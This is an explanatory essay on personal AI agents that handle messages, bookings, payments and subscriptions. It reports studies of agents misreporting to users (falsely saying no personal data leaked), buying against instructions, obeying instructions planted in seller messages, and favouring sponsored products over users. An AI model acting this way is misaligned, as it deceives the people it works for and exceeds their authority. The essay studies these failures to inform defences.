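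The two results are compatible because considering the recipient can lead an agent to leave a fact out, whereas a list of approved substitutes gives it something to put in its place. Priya can agree to 11:30 without even a vague statement about the user's health.

In Wang and Jiang's test, agents without privacy instructions fully or partly disclosed 40% to 67% of the private items when one user's specialised agents worked together, such as a health agent helping a social agent plan a dinner. The rate was 21% to 30% when an agent carried messages between two people. Private details can therefore spread among a user's own agents before any of them writes to an outsider.

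An agent can also reveal information about its user without writing it. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, gives the example of an agent that registers its user through a route meant for one religious congregation. Similarly, an agent that turns down every invitation for Friday evening may hint at its user's religion.

Users also cannot rely on the agent to report such leaks. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which *AgentTell* found a leak, the agent told its user outright that it had disclosed no personal details. All six models in the study did this.

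### Incoming messages are information

A message from someone else, like the Marketplace buyer's question about an address, is information and not an instruction from the user. Priya's reply "11:30 works" gives the agent the fact it needed to finish a job the user gave it. If she writes "Please send me the client's file too", the agent learns only that she wants the file, and the user decides whether to send it.

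Treating a message as an instruction is even riskier when agents write to each other, because an agent may not question, as a person might, why a meeting request needs private data. Microsoft describes an earlier experiment on a network of agents in which a single malicious message led agents to disclose private data and then pass the message on.

### How people judge messages written by AI

A message that reveals nothing private may still lose some of its value if the recipient learns that AI helped write it. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Half of them saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" on the message. The table shows how warm 280 people thought John was, on a scale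 from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boasting | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem clearly less warm when he gave thanks or apologised. It made him seem slightly warmer when he boasted or blamed, but those small increases could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence about the sender, whether the message is kind or unkind.

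A smaller study of 119 people tested this more directly. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message, and the score was the first rating divided by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't indicate whether the sender is warm or cold. With the label, the score for the apology fell from 0.75 to 0.50 and the score for the blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the rise was not significant by itself.

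People rarely took the label as a sign of bad character. When asked why John had used AI, they most often thought he needed help finding the words. But they rated him less competent, at 4.09 instead of 4.70.

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar found harsher judgements in two experiments with more than 1,300 people. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes the first, in which 647 adults read an email such as a thank-you from a friend or a nanny's job application. When people knew that AI had generated a message, they called the sender "lazy" and "insincere", according to Molnar's article in Katie Couric Media, *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. People may have judged these senders more harshly than John because AI wrote their entire messages, while he only had help with his.

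People who were not told who wrote the message assumed that a person had written it, and they thought well of the sender. According to the University of Michigan, even people who write with AI themselves responded this way. A user whose agent does not disclose that it wrote a message therefore gets credit for a thoughtful note, at least until someone finds out.

A message can lose credit even when a person wrote it. In *The illusion of empathy*, people rated how authentic a supportive message seemed, then learned who had written it. The rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the author was an AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was a stranger, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. People probably valued hearing from someone close to them, so a note from a human secretary might lose about as much credit as one from an AI.

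*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports a different result from two experiments in which players with real money at stake decided whether to trust someone who had written to them. They mostly trusted people who disclosed AI help as much as those who had written alone. A player can reasonably care more about whether a partner will keep a promise than about how warm the partner is. These experiments may be the closer guide for an agent arranging a meeting or selling a keyboard, and the other experiments for an agent sending condolences.

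In Khadpe and colleagues' scenario, John at least decided to apologise. An agent that replies on its own may apologise before its user has heard that anything went wrong, as Muse did after the keyboard sale, and such an apology is no evidence of what the user feels.

### Should the agent tell recipients?

Recipients have good reasons to want to know when an AI wrote a message. Ana might write more freely to a friend than to software that keeps notes in a company's data centre. She might also double-check an arrangement before paying a babysitter if she knew that her friend hadn't seen it. People rarely suspect AI on their own, so they usually can't make these choices unless someone tells them. A recipient who finds out later may also start to doubt messages that the user really did write.

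Labelling every message has drawbacks too. A line about AI under "Running ten minutes late" is no use to the recipient, and people who see it on every message will probably stop reading it. A label can also be unfair to somebody who thought hard about an apology and only wanted help with the wording. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people express more empathy, especially those who had struggled to do so. These people would get less credit for trying if labels were compulsory. A label might also reveal something private about a user who has dyslexia or is writing in a second language.

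The law covers only part of this. From August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This seems to cover an agent that answers Ana on its own, but not a draft that the user reads and sends, because Ana is then dealing with her friend.

A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or almost all automated, so an agent that sometimes writes from a person's own account may fall outside it. No general US federal law requires people to label private messages that AI helped to write.

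A sensible disclosure rule for personal agents would depend on whether the user approved the message. If she wrote it or read it before it went out, the message is hers, and she can decide whether to mention the agent's help. If the agent is replying on its own, it should say so in its first message, for example "This is Maya's AI assistant. I can arrange a time, and she'll confirm anything else." It should repeat this before the other person commits to something important, and it should never deny being an AI or pretend to be the user.

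The rule relies on users reading what they approve, and some won't. It also gets messy when one conversation mixes messages the user has approved with messages she hasn't. To handle this, the harness can add a short line to each unapproved message, since it has a record of her approvals and the model might leave the line out.

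## Bookings and one-off purchases

If an agent books a plane ticket for the wrong day, the mistake costs the user the full fare, and the airline can hold her to the contract. Before an agent buys anything, its user needs to know which step makes the purchase binding and what she is agreeing to.

### From search to ticket

Suppose Maya tells her agent, "Get Dan and me to Lisbon by June 12, back on the 19th, for under $1,300 in total." The agent works through the airline's website in roughly this order:

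| Step | What it commits Maya to | How she can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for fares | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Choose a flight and fare type | Nothing yet, but the fare type determines the refund terms | Go back a page |
| Enter names and birth dates | Nothing, but the airline now has the data | She can't take the data back |
| Accept the terms | The airline's rules, if she goes on to buy | Leave the page |
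| Pay | The full fare | Only as the fare's terms and the law allow |

A purchase normally becomes binding at payment, so the agent's last chance to ask the user is just before paying. This point can be less clear on a travel site, which may take payment before requesting the ticket from the airline. An agent should therefore report a flight as booked only when it has a ticket number.

Maya should see the important terms before she pays, because they may include "no refunds". An agent might otherwise treat accepting them as a formality. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a user may have given an agent enough freedom to accept terms without stopping.

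Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, is developing a shopping agent with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The development plan in its *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* rates researching a product as low in complexity, buying it as medium to high, and returning it as high. A return involves deadlines, refund rules, a courier and a check that the money has arrived. An agent that is good at buying may therefore be much worse at returning what it bought.

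### What a good confirmation contains

"Book flights to Lisbon for $1,284?" is easy to approve and leaves out nearly everything that could be wrong. A better confirmation would contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Difference from the request | You asked to be there by June 12. This lands on the 13th, because flights that arrive in time start at $1,710. |
| Exact item | Two economy returns, Newark to Lisbon, one checked bag each |
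| Names | Maya Chen and Daniel Ruiz, as on their passports |
| Dates | Leaves Saturday, June 12, 9:40 pm. Return leaves Saturday, June 19, 11:15 am. |
| Full price | $1,284, including taxes and bags |
| Cancellation | Full refund for 24 hours after booking, then none |
| Deadline | The airline holds this price until 8 pm today |

The difference between the booking and the request belongs at the top because Maya is unlikely to notice it herself. Both include the date "June 12", so someone reading quickly would assume they match. In Yang's experiment, most people who got the wrong letter sent it.

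Passenger names need checking because "Dan" in an address book may be "Daniel" on a passport, and airlines often charge to correct a name. The harness should copy the price, dates and terms from the airline's checkout page, since the model may have misread them.

### When an approval should lapse

Maya approves a $1,284 booking at noon. When the agent reaches the payment page twenty minutes later, the price has risen to $1,334, so the agent has to ask her again. It should also ask if the price is unchanged but the fare no longer includes a bag or is no longer refundable.

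A strict rule would make the agent ask about even a one-dollar price increase. Maya can avoid this by approving a range, such as "up to $1,300 if nothing else changes". The agent doesn't need to ask again if the price drops for the same ticket on the same terms, but a lower price often means a more restrictive fare.

Giving the user time to review a booking is often better than asking for a quick decision. For flights booked directly with an airline at least seven days before departure, US rules require the airline, for 24 hours, either to hold the quoted fare without payment or to allow cancellation without a penalty. If Maya does nothing during an unpaid hold, she loses the fare but keeps her money. With free cancellation, she would keep the ticket even if it is wrong, so an agent that relies on this option should remind her before the deadline.

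Hotels often charge extra for a refundable room. Suppose a room costs $480 non-refundable and $510 refundable. If p is the chance that Maya will cancel in time, the refundable room costs her (1 − p) × $510 on average, while the other always costs $480. The refundable room is cheaper on average when p is above about 6%. Since p includes only cancellations the user makes, a user who never checks the booking gets nothing for the extra $30.

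### Payment mandates

A shop that receives an order from an agent usually can't tell what the user approved. Payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025. AP2 instead relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase needs two linked mandates. The *checkout mandate* goes to the seller and covers what the agent may buy. The *payment mandate* goes to the companies that handle the money and covers payment for that particular order. UCP, a related protocol for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

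If Maya is present, her flight booking would go like this:

1. The airline creates a file with the flights, names and price, and signs it.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. Maya reads the order there and signs.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
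5. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandate to the airline, which checks that the order is the one it created.
6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The mandates contain a *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of the airline's file. If the fare rises by $50, the airline has to issue a new file with a different hash, so Maya's signature no longer matches and her approval lapses automatically.

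AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. Maya could sign an *open mandate* with limits, such as two seats to Lisbon for no more than $1,300. When the agent finds a flight, it signs a final mandate with its own key, and the airline and card company check the purchase against her limits. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. To prevent several purchases under one permission, an agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a signed rejection.

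The strength of this evidence depends on who produced it. One company may play several or all of AP2's roles, so the maker of the agent could also run the screen where Maya gives her approval. Whoever checks a mandate may also rely on a list of trusted agent companies instead of the user's own key. In that case, the signature shows that the company vouches for Maya's approval, which is weaker evidence if her dispute is with that company.

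### A valid charge for a purchase nobody requested

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example of a different problem. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent finds one and orders it anyway.

A user asks an agent to search for an item but not buy it, then finds a charge for it and disputes the charge. The shop has a record of an order from her account, the payment service has a record of a valid charge, and the agent's maker has a record of her instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access token that she had approved weeks earlier and that still allowed purchases. The shop had no way to see that her latest request was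 only for a search.

Luitel proposes sending a task's limits along with the task. The agent's maker would turn the request into a rule, "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show it to the user for approval. The maker would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the rule. Every company involved would store the same temporary task number, and the shop would check the rule before accepting an order. The user would get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy a shirt and the shop had blocked the purchase.

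AP2 would stop the simplest version of this mistake. A shop that follows it must refuse an agent's order if it has no checkout mandate, and a user who only wants a search has no reason to sign one. But an agent can still use a saved card on a shop's ordinary website, which doesn't require a mandate.

A mandate can also be wrong from the start. The agent prepares it based on its interpretation of the user's request, and AP2 leaves that interpretation to the agent's maker. Suppose the agent misreads the shirt request and shows the user "Shirt, up to $30". She takes this for a search filter and signs. The record now contains a valid permission to buy, although she had told the agent not to. To guard against this, the screen could show her original words beside the permission: "You wrote: do not buy it. Signing this allows a purchase."

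The agent's maker should also keep the original request so that a court or bank can compare it with the mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence, how a user can get it, or who bears the loss.

US policy has not closed this gap. The AI AGENT Act would generally require agents like Maya's to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed starting with agents that work inside organisations and perhaps turning to consumer agents later.

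### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user will usually have to pay unless the seller accepts a return. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to someone the user has given a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorised. Kiplinger's account relies largely on an interview with Aaron Painter, whose company, Nametag, sells identity checks, but the wording of US law supports the same conclusion.

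The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. An agent told not to buy has no actual authority, but the bank can argue that it had apparent authority because its user connected the account and saved the card, and the shop reasonably relied on that.

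Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, is harsher on consumers. Under its official commentary, a consumer who gives someone the means to make payments is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Both rules were written for people, and it is unsettled how courts would apply them to software. The table shows the likely result for a US credit card.

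| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief breaks into the account and buys a shirt | The card issuer or the shop, apart from at most $50 |
| The shop sends a different shirt from the one ordered | The shop, if the user disputes the charge in time |
| The agent, asked to buy a shirt, orders the wrong size | The user, unless the shop takes it back |
| The agent, asked only to search, buys a shirt | Unsettled, but probably the user at first |
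| Hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying | Unsettled |

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user's right to return it depends on where they live and what was bought. In the EU and the UK, people can generally cancel an online order for goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, where an agent's mistake can be most expensive. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase.

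According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The protection may cover only certain agents or kinds of mistake, so a user should read the conditions before relying on it.

It is also unclear when the agent's maker has to pay. The maker will often try to limit its liability in its terms, and few courts have considered the question. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers injury and damage to property or data, so a user couldn't rely on it to recover the cost of a wasted hotel booking.

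Painter recommends giving an agent a separate bank account with a small balance and turning on instant alerts. The balance sets a limit on losses that the agent can't override. In the United States, however, payments from a bank account have weaker legal protection than credit card payments. A single-use credit card number with a spending limit, where the issuer offers one, can cap the loss and keep the stronger protection.

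### How sellers can sway an agent

An agent can follow every spending limit and still choose badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed in which column they preferred. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed.

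People also tend to look at the top of a page first. But if many people used the same model, its quirks would affect all their purchases, so a seller who discovered one could exploit it across many buyers. Allouah and colleagues found that small changes to a product's description, aimed at AI buyers, could substantially increase the product's share of sales.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, tested agents that could talk to sellers in a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents acting for customers looked for services such as a restaurant meal. They were so ready to accept the first offer that replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. When some sellers planted instructions in their messages, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to those sellers, while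 Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The harness can also reduce the problem, even with the same model. It could collect several offers, shuffle them and remove badges such as "Top pick" before passing them to the model. For Maya's trip, it could also list the total price with bags beside each fare, so that the model doesn't pick a fare that looks cheap only because it excludes bags.

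### When the agent's maker has a favourite

A seller's tricks work against both the user and the agent's maker, but with a commission, the maker gains when the user gets a worse deal. Suppose a partner hotel costs $240 a night and pays the maker 15%, while a better hotel costs $190 and pays the maker nothing. If the agent books the partner hotel, the user pays $50 more a night for a worse hotel and the maker earns $36 a night.

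In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where one choice benefited the company running the assistant and another benefited the user. Most of the models put the company's interests first in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that was almost twice as expensive, and in 94%, GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options. The tests suggest that a company could get such behaviour without training a special model, though they don't show that any company sells recommendations in this way.

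Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), discuss Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can recommend and buy products, including some from other companies' websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising affect its recommendations. Users have no good way to check whether Amazon is steering them, though the lack of disclosure isn't evidence that it is.

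Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that such companies should owe their users a *duty of loyalty*, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall both on the company that trained the model and on the company that offers the agent. They would have to:

- disclose commissions and other deals that could influence the agent;
- keep the agent from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
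- use data from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

Disclosure alone would be easier, but a user who learned about the hotel's commission could look elsewhere only if she had time to investigate and a reasonable alternative. With an agent, she may never see the $190 hotel, and she couldn't learn what she had missed from a line reading "We may earn a commission."

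The duty would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users wouldn't see breaches and would usually lose little money from each one, so private lawsuits wouldn't be enough. They also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But a company that profits from an expensive hotel booking is unlikely to count it as a harmful incident. An outside tester could do more by sending the agent the same request many times, with and without a commission, and comparing the bookings.

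A company could also object that "best" is a matter of judgement. The partner hotel may be closer to the station or have a more flexible cancellation policy, and a firm that feared a lawsuit over every recommendation might show long lists instead of choosing. The proposal partly addresses this by prohibiting only steering that does material harm. A more serious concern is that a strict duty might push Meta, which plans to fund Muse from transactions, to charge a larger share of its users. Setting the same commission rate for every hotel would reduce the conflict of interest, though the company would still earn more from an expensive booking than from a cheap one or none.

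The proposal is also narrower than its examples suggest. It would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, which already have duties of this kind, so it wouldn't cover the partner hotel at first. And loyalty wouldn't stop an agent from favoring the top row, because even a perfectly loyal agent could lack the competence to avoid it.

Consumer Reports and Stanford are trying to avoid the conflict by building an agent that is "loyal by design". In their example, the agent uses Consumer Reports' tests to find dishwashers, orders the one the user picks and later returns it. This design would remove a shop's influence over the shortlist, but so far they have only described a plan and have not reported results.

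### Businesses that refuse agents

Some sellers don't want agents on their sites at all. The main legal test is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the Assistant to shop on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click.

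Amazon told Perplexity to stay out of its store and sued in November 2025. It complained that the Assistant didn't identify itself as an agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. In March 2026 a federal court in California provisionally sided with Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that under this ruling a user's permission might not be enough if the website prohibits agents.

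The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (Smith, 2026). Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and had to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court found that the user had accessed them, using the Assistant as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping with such access, and it considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

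Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter. It concerned a temporary order, and the court limited it to the facts of the case. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since turned to those terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The case is back in the lower court, which has not decided the contract question.

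Amazon also began blocking Muse that weekend, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's shop from the agent. Users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

The Perplexity ruling may help Meta less than it seems. The court stressed that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because Comet runs on the user's machine. Muse and dots use a browser in their makers' data centres, so a company's computer contacts the shop directly. A court could still decide that the user is the one gaining access, but it would have to extend that ruling's reasoning.

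Amazon has some good arguments. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can't see passwords. It also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Both companies could be right, since an agent that ignores advertisements may save its user money and reduce Amazon's revenue.

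A shop can fairly expect to know when it is dealing with software, if only to check the agent's mandate or stop a faulty agent from ordering 500 shirts. But as long as shops can use that information to block every rival's agent, the companies that make agents have a reason to hide it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will agree on common rules.

Until they do, an agent that is refused should stop and tell its user. If it disguises itself and tries again, it risks her account, because she agreed to the shop's terms. It can still compare prices elsewhere, or give her the name of the product so she can buy it herself.

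## Subscriptions and other recurring charges

Maya pays for her flight to Lisbon once, but if her agent signs her up for a photo-editing app, the seller can charge her card every month until somebody stops it. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) uses that term for any sale in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Such sales are common. In an EU survey reported by the law firm Freshfields, 51% of people had bought, used, renewed or cancelled a digital subscription in the past year, and 33% had started a free trial.

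An agent can go wrong by deciding separately whether to ask about each small charge. Suppose there is a 3% chance that Maya no longer wants a $15 subscription, and she catches 60% of mistakes when asked. Asking about this month's charge prevents an expected loss of 27 cents (0.03 × 0.6 × $15), which is less than the 50 cents' worth of attention the question takes. The same calculation applies every month, so the agent would never ask. If it treats the next twelve charges as one $180 decision, asking prevents an expected loss of $3.24 and is clearly worthwhile.

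### Starting, renewing, changing and cancelling

A user who says "manage my subscriptions" could mean any of four things, and they need different authority.

| Action | What it does | Authority the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Creates a series of later charges | Approval of the later price and the first charge date, even if today's price is zero |
| Renew | Happens unless somebody prevents it | A standing rule with a price limit and a review date, or a fresh answer before the deadline |
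| Change | Alters the price, the features or the length of the contract | Approval of the new terms, even if the price falls |
| Cancel | Ends the charges, and sometimes much else | Approval for this subscription, after the user has seen what she would lose |

The effects of changing a subscription are easy to underestimate. When an agent tries to get a phone bill lowered, the company may offer $10 off a month in return for a new two-year contract. Someone who asked for a lower bill hasn't agreed to stay for two years. Sellers also offer discounts to customers who are trying to leave. An agent told to cancel should turn down "three months at half price" and tell the user about the offer, because accepting would keep the subscription going.

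### A free trial that becomes $15 a month

Suppose Maya writes on March 1, "Get me the free trial of that photo editor so I can do the wedding pictures." The trial lasts 14 days and requires a card. *EU proposal would require consent* (Nordqvist, 2026) contrasts two designs for such trials. One charges the card automatically when the trial ends, and the other stops the paid features until the customer sees the price and chooses to continue. Maya's app charges automatically.

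Her request covers the trial and, at a stretch, giving the card number, but not the first $15 charge, because she asked for something free and only for one job.

| Date | What happens | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The trial starts | Show her "free until March 15, then $15 a month" and ask what to do if she can't be reached later |
| March 11 | Four days remain | Ask whether to keep or cancel it, and check that she has saved the pictures |
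| March 15 | The first $15 charge, if she keeps it | Record the price she approved and a date to review it |
| September 10 | She has paid $90 | Ask once whether she still wants it |
| November 1 | The seller announces $18 from November 15 | Ask before the new price applies |

The price rise increases Maya's first-year cost from $180 to $192, with eight charges of $15 and four of $18. As with the flight, the agent needs her approval again for a higher price unless it is within a limit she has already set, such as "keep it while it costs less than $20". The seller may treat her silence as acceptance of the new price, but her agent shouldn't.

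The question on March 1 about what to do if she can't be reached deals with the case in which Maya doesn't answer on March 11. If the agent cancels and she wanted the app, she loses r, the cost of getting it back. If it does nothing and she didn't want the app, she loses L, the charges she pays before noticing. When p is the chance that she wants to keep it, cancelling is the better default if

p < L / (L + r).

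If she would notice after four charges, L is $60. Signing up again might be $10 worth of trouble for her, so the agent should cancel unless it is more than 86% likely that she wants the app. But if cancelling would delete edits worth $500 to her, the threshold falls to about 11%, and the better default is usually to pay the $15 and keep trying to reach her. The agent can use this calculation to recommend a default on March 1, but Maya has to choose it, so that if she later doesn't reply, the agent can do what she chose.

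A spending limit on the card is only a partial safeguard, because blocking a payment doesn't end the contract. A $15 limit would block the $18 charge, but the seller may then suspend the account, keep billing her or send the debt to a collector.

### When cancelling costs more than paying

People often think of cancelling as the cautious choice because it stops money from leaving the account. It can still do more damage than another month's charge:

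| What she could lose | Example | What the agent should check first |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A storage service deletes her photos some weeks after she leaves | Whether a complete copy exists elsewhere and opens |
| An old price | She pays $9, and new customers pay $15 | Whether she could return at $9 |
| Other people's access | Her parents and sister use her family plan | Who else is on the plan |
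| A termination fee | She is four months into a yearly contract, billed at $15 a month | The end date and the fee |

Suppose the fee in the last row is half of the remaining payments. With eight months left, Maya owes $120 if she stays and $60 if she cancels, so cancelling saves her $60 but she loses eight months of the service. With the old price, a three-month break saves her $27, but she then pays $6 more each month, which adds up to more than she saved within five months of returning.

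An agent can avoid some of this damage by cancelling early. Many services let a customer cancel and keep access until the end of the paid period, so cancelling the day after a payment may give her almost a month to change her mind, instead of the few hours she would have if the agent waited until the last evening. The agent should also save the seller's confirmation and check the next statement to make sure the charges have stopped.

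An agent that reads Maya's email and bank statements may notice a subscription she hasn't used for 60 days. That is good evidence that she has forgotten about it, but there are other explanations. She may ski only in winter, or pay for a backup service she hopes never to need. Her sister may watch the films, or Maya may use the service on a device the agent can't see. If seven in ten unused subscriptions are unwanted, an agent that cancels ten of them will cancel about three that she wanted.

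The agent should show the user a list: "You haven't opened these three since August. Together they cost $41 a month. Cancel any?" If she replies, "Cancel anything I don't use for 60 days," she has given the agent a standing rule. The agent should still show her the first few cases before it acts, because when she wrote the rule she may have forgotten a backup service that runs without being opened.

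### Do web agents fall for manipulative pages?

A seller's website may mislead or obstruct even an agent with clear instructions. *Dark patterns* are page designs that push people into choices that benefit the company. A sign-up page may have a box for a paid extra already ticked, hide the "No thanks" link in small grey type, or word a question so that "Continue" means "Keep my plan". Cancelling can also take many steps. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that leaving Amazon Prime involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad". Amazon settled the case in 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

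*SusBench* (2025) tested five agents on 313 tasks by adding nine kinds of dark pattern to 55 real consumer websites. The 29 people who tried the altered sites mostly didn't notice that researchers had changed them. People and agents both often fell for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted more obvious tricks. Agents are thus most vulnerable to the tricks that can start an unwanted subscription without anyone noticing.

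Other experiments measured overall failure rates. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on mock shops, streaming services and news sites where each dark pattern could be switched on or off. When a page contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which has 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites, dark patterns steered leading agents to the seller's preferred outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people.

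The two rates differ partly because the researchers chose different tricks and tasks, so neither predicts how often an agent would fail on an ordinary website. The comparison with people is more informative because people and agents faced the same designs. *DECEPTICON* also found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible to the tricks. All of these agents are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the finding about larger models and longer reasoning is a reason not to assume they will.

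In *DECEPTICON*, neither warning the agent in its instructions nor having a second model watch for tricks consistently reduced the failures. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covered 16 kinds of dark pattern, suggests why a warning may not be enough. Agents often didn't recognise the trick, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) is about a similar problem on phones, where agents accept pop-ups to complete a task.

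Tang and colleagues also had people supervise the agents. Supervision helped avoid more of the tricks, but it took effort, and supervisors could focus so narrowly on one part of the screen that they missed others. People who worked alone failed for different reasons, mainly habit and mental shortcuts. So a person watching an agent cancel a subscription may catch some of its mistakes but miss the ones she would have made herself.

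Checking the final order may work better than trying to spot the trick. As with a payment mandate, the harness could compare the order with what the user approved, and stop if the order contains an extra item or a repeating charge. A preselected box would then matter much less, because the order would show its effect. This check wouldn't help if the seller left the repeating charge out of the order summary and mentioned it only in the terms.

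### Subscription law at the end of 2026

In the United States, the main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. When an online seller treats silence as consent, the law requires it to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2024 the FTC adopted a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, just before its main requirements were due to take effect. Bode, in *click to cancel*, blames the judges' politics. The court's stated reason was that the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and benefits.

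States and cities have been passing their own rules, and *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) says this trend has wide public support. *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start since October 1, 2026. California also requires notice of a price rise 7 to 30 days before it takes effect, which gives an agent time to ask its user whether to keep the subscription.

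The United Kingdom passed its subscription rules in 2024 but hasn't yet brought them into force. The government has moved the start forward by three months (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Andy Burnham's Subscription Trap Ban*). The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* would take effect on January 1, 2027, and cover only contracts made from then on. Parliament still has to approve the draft.

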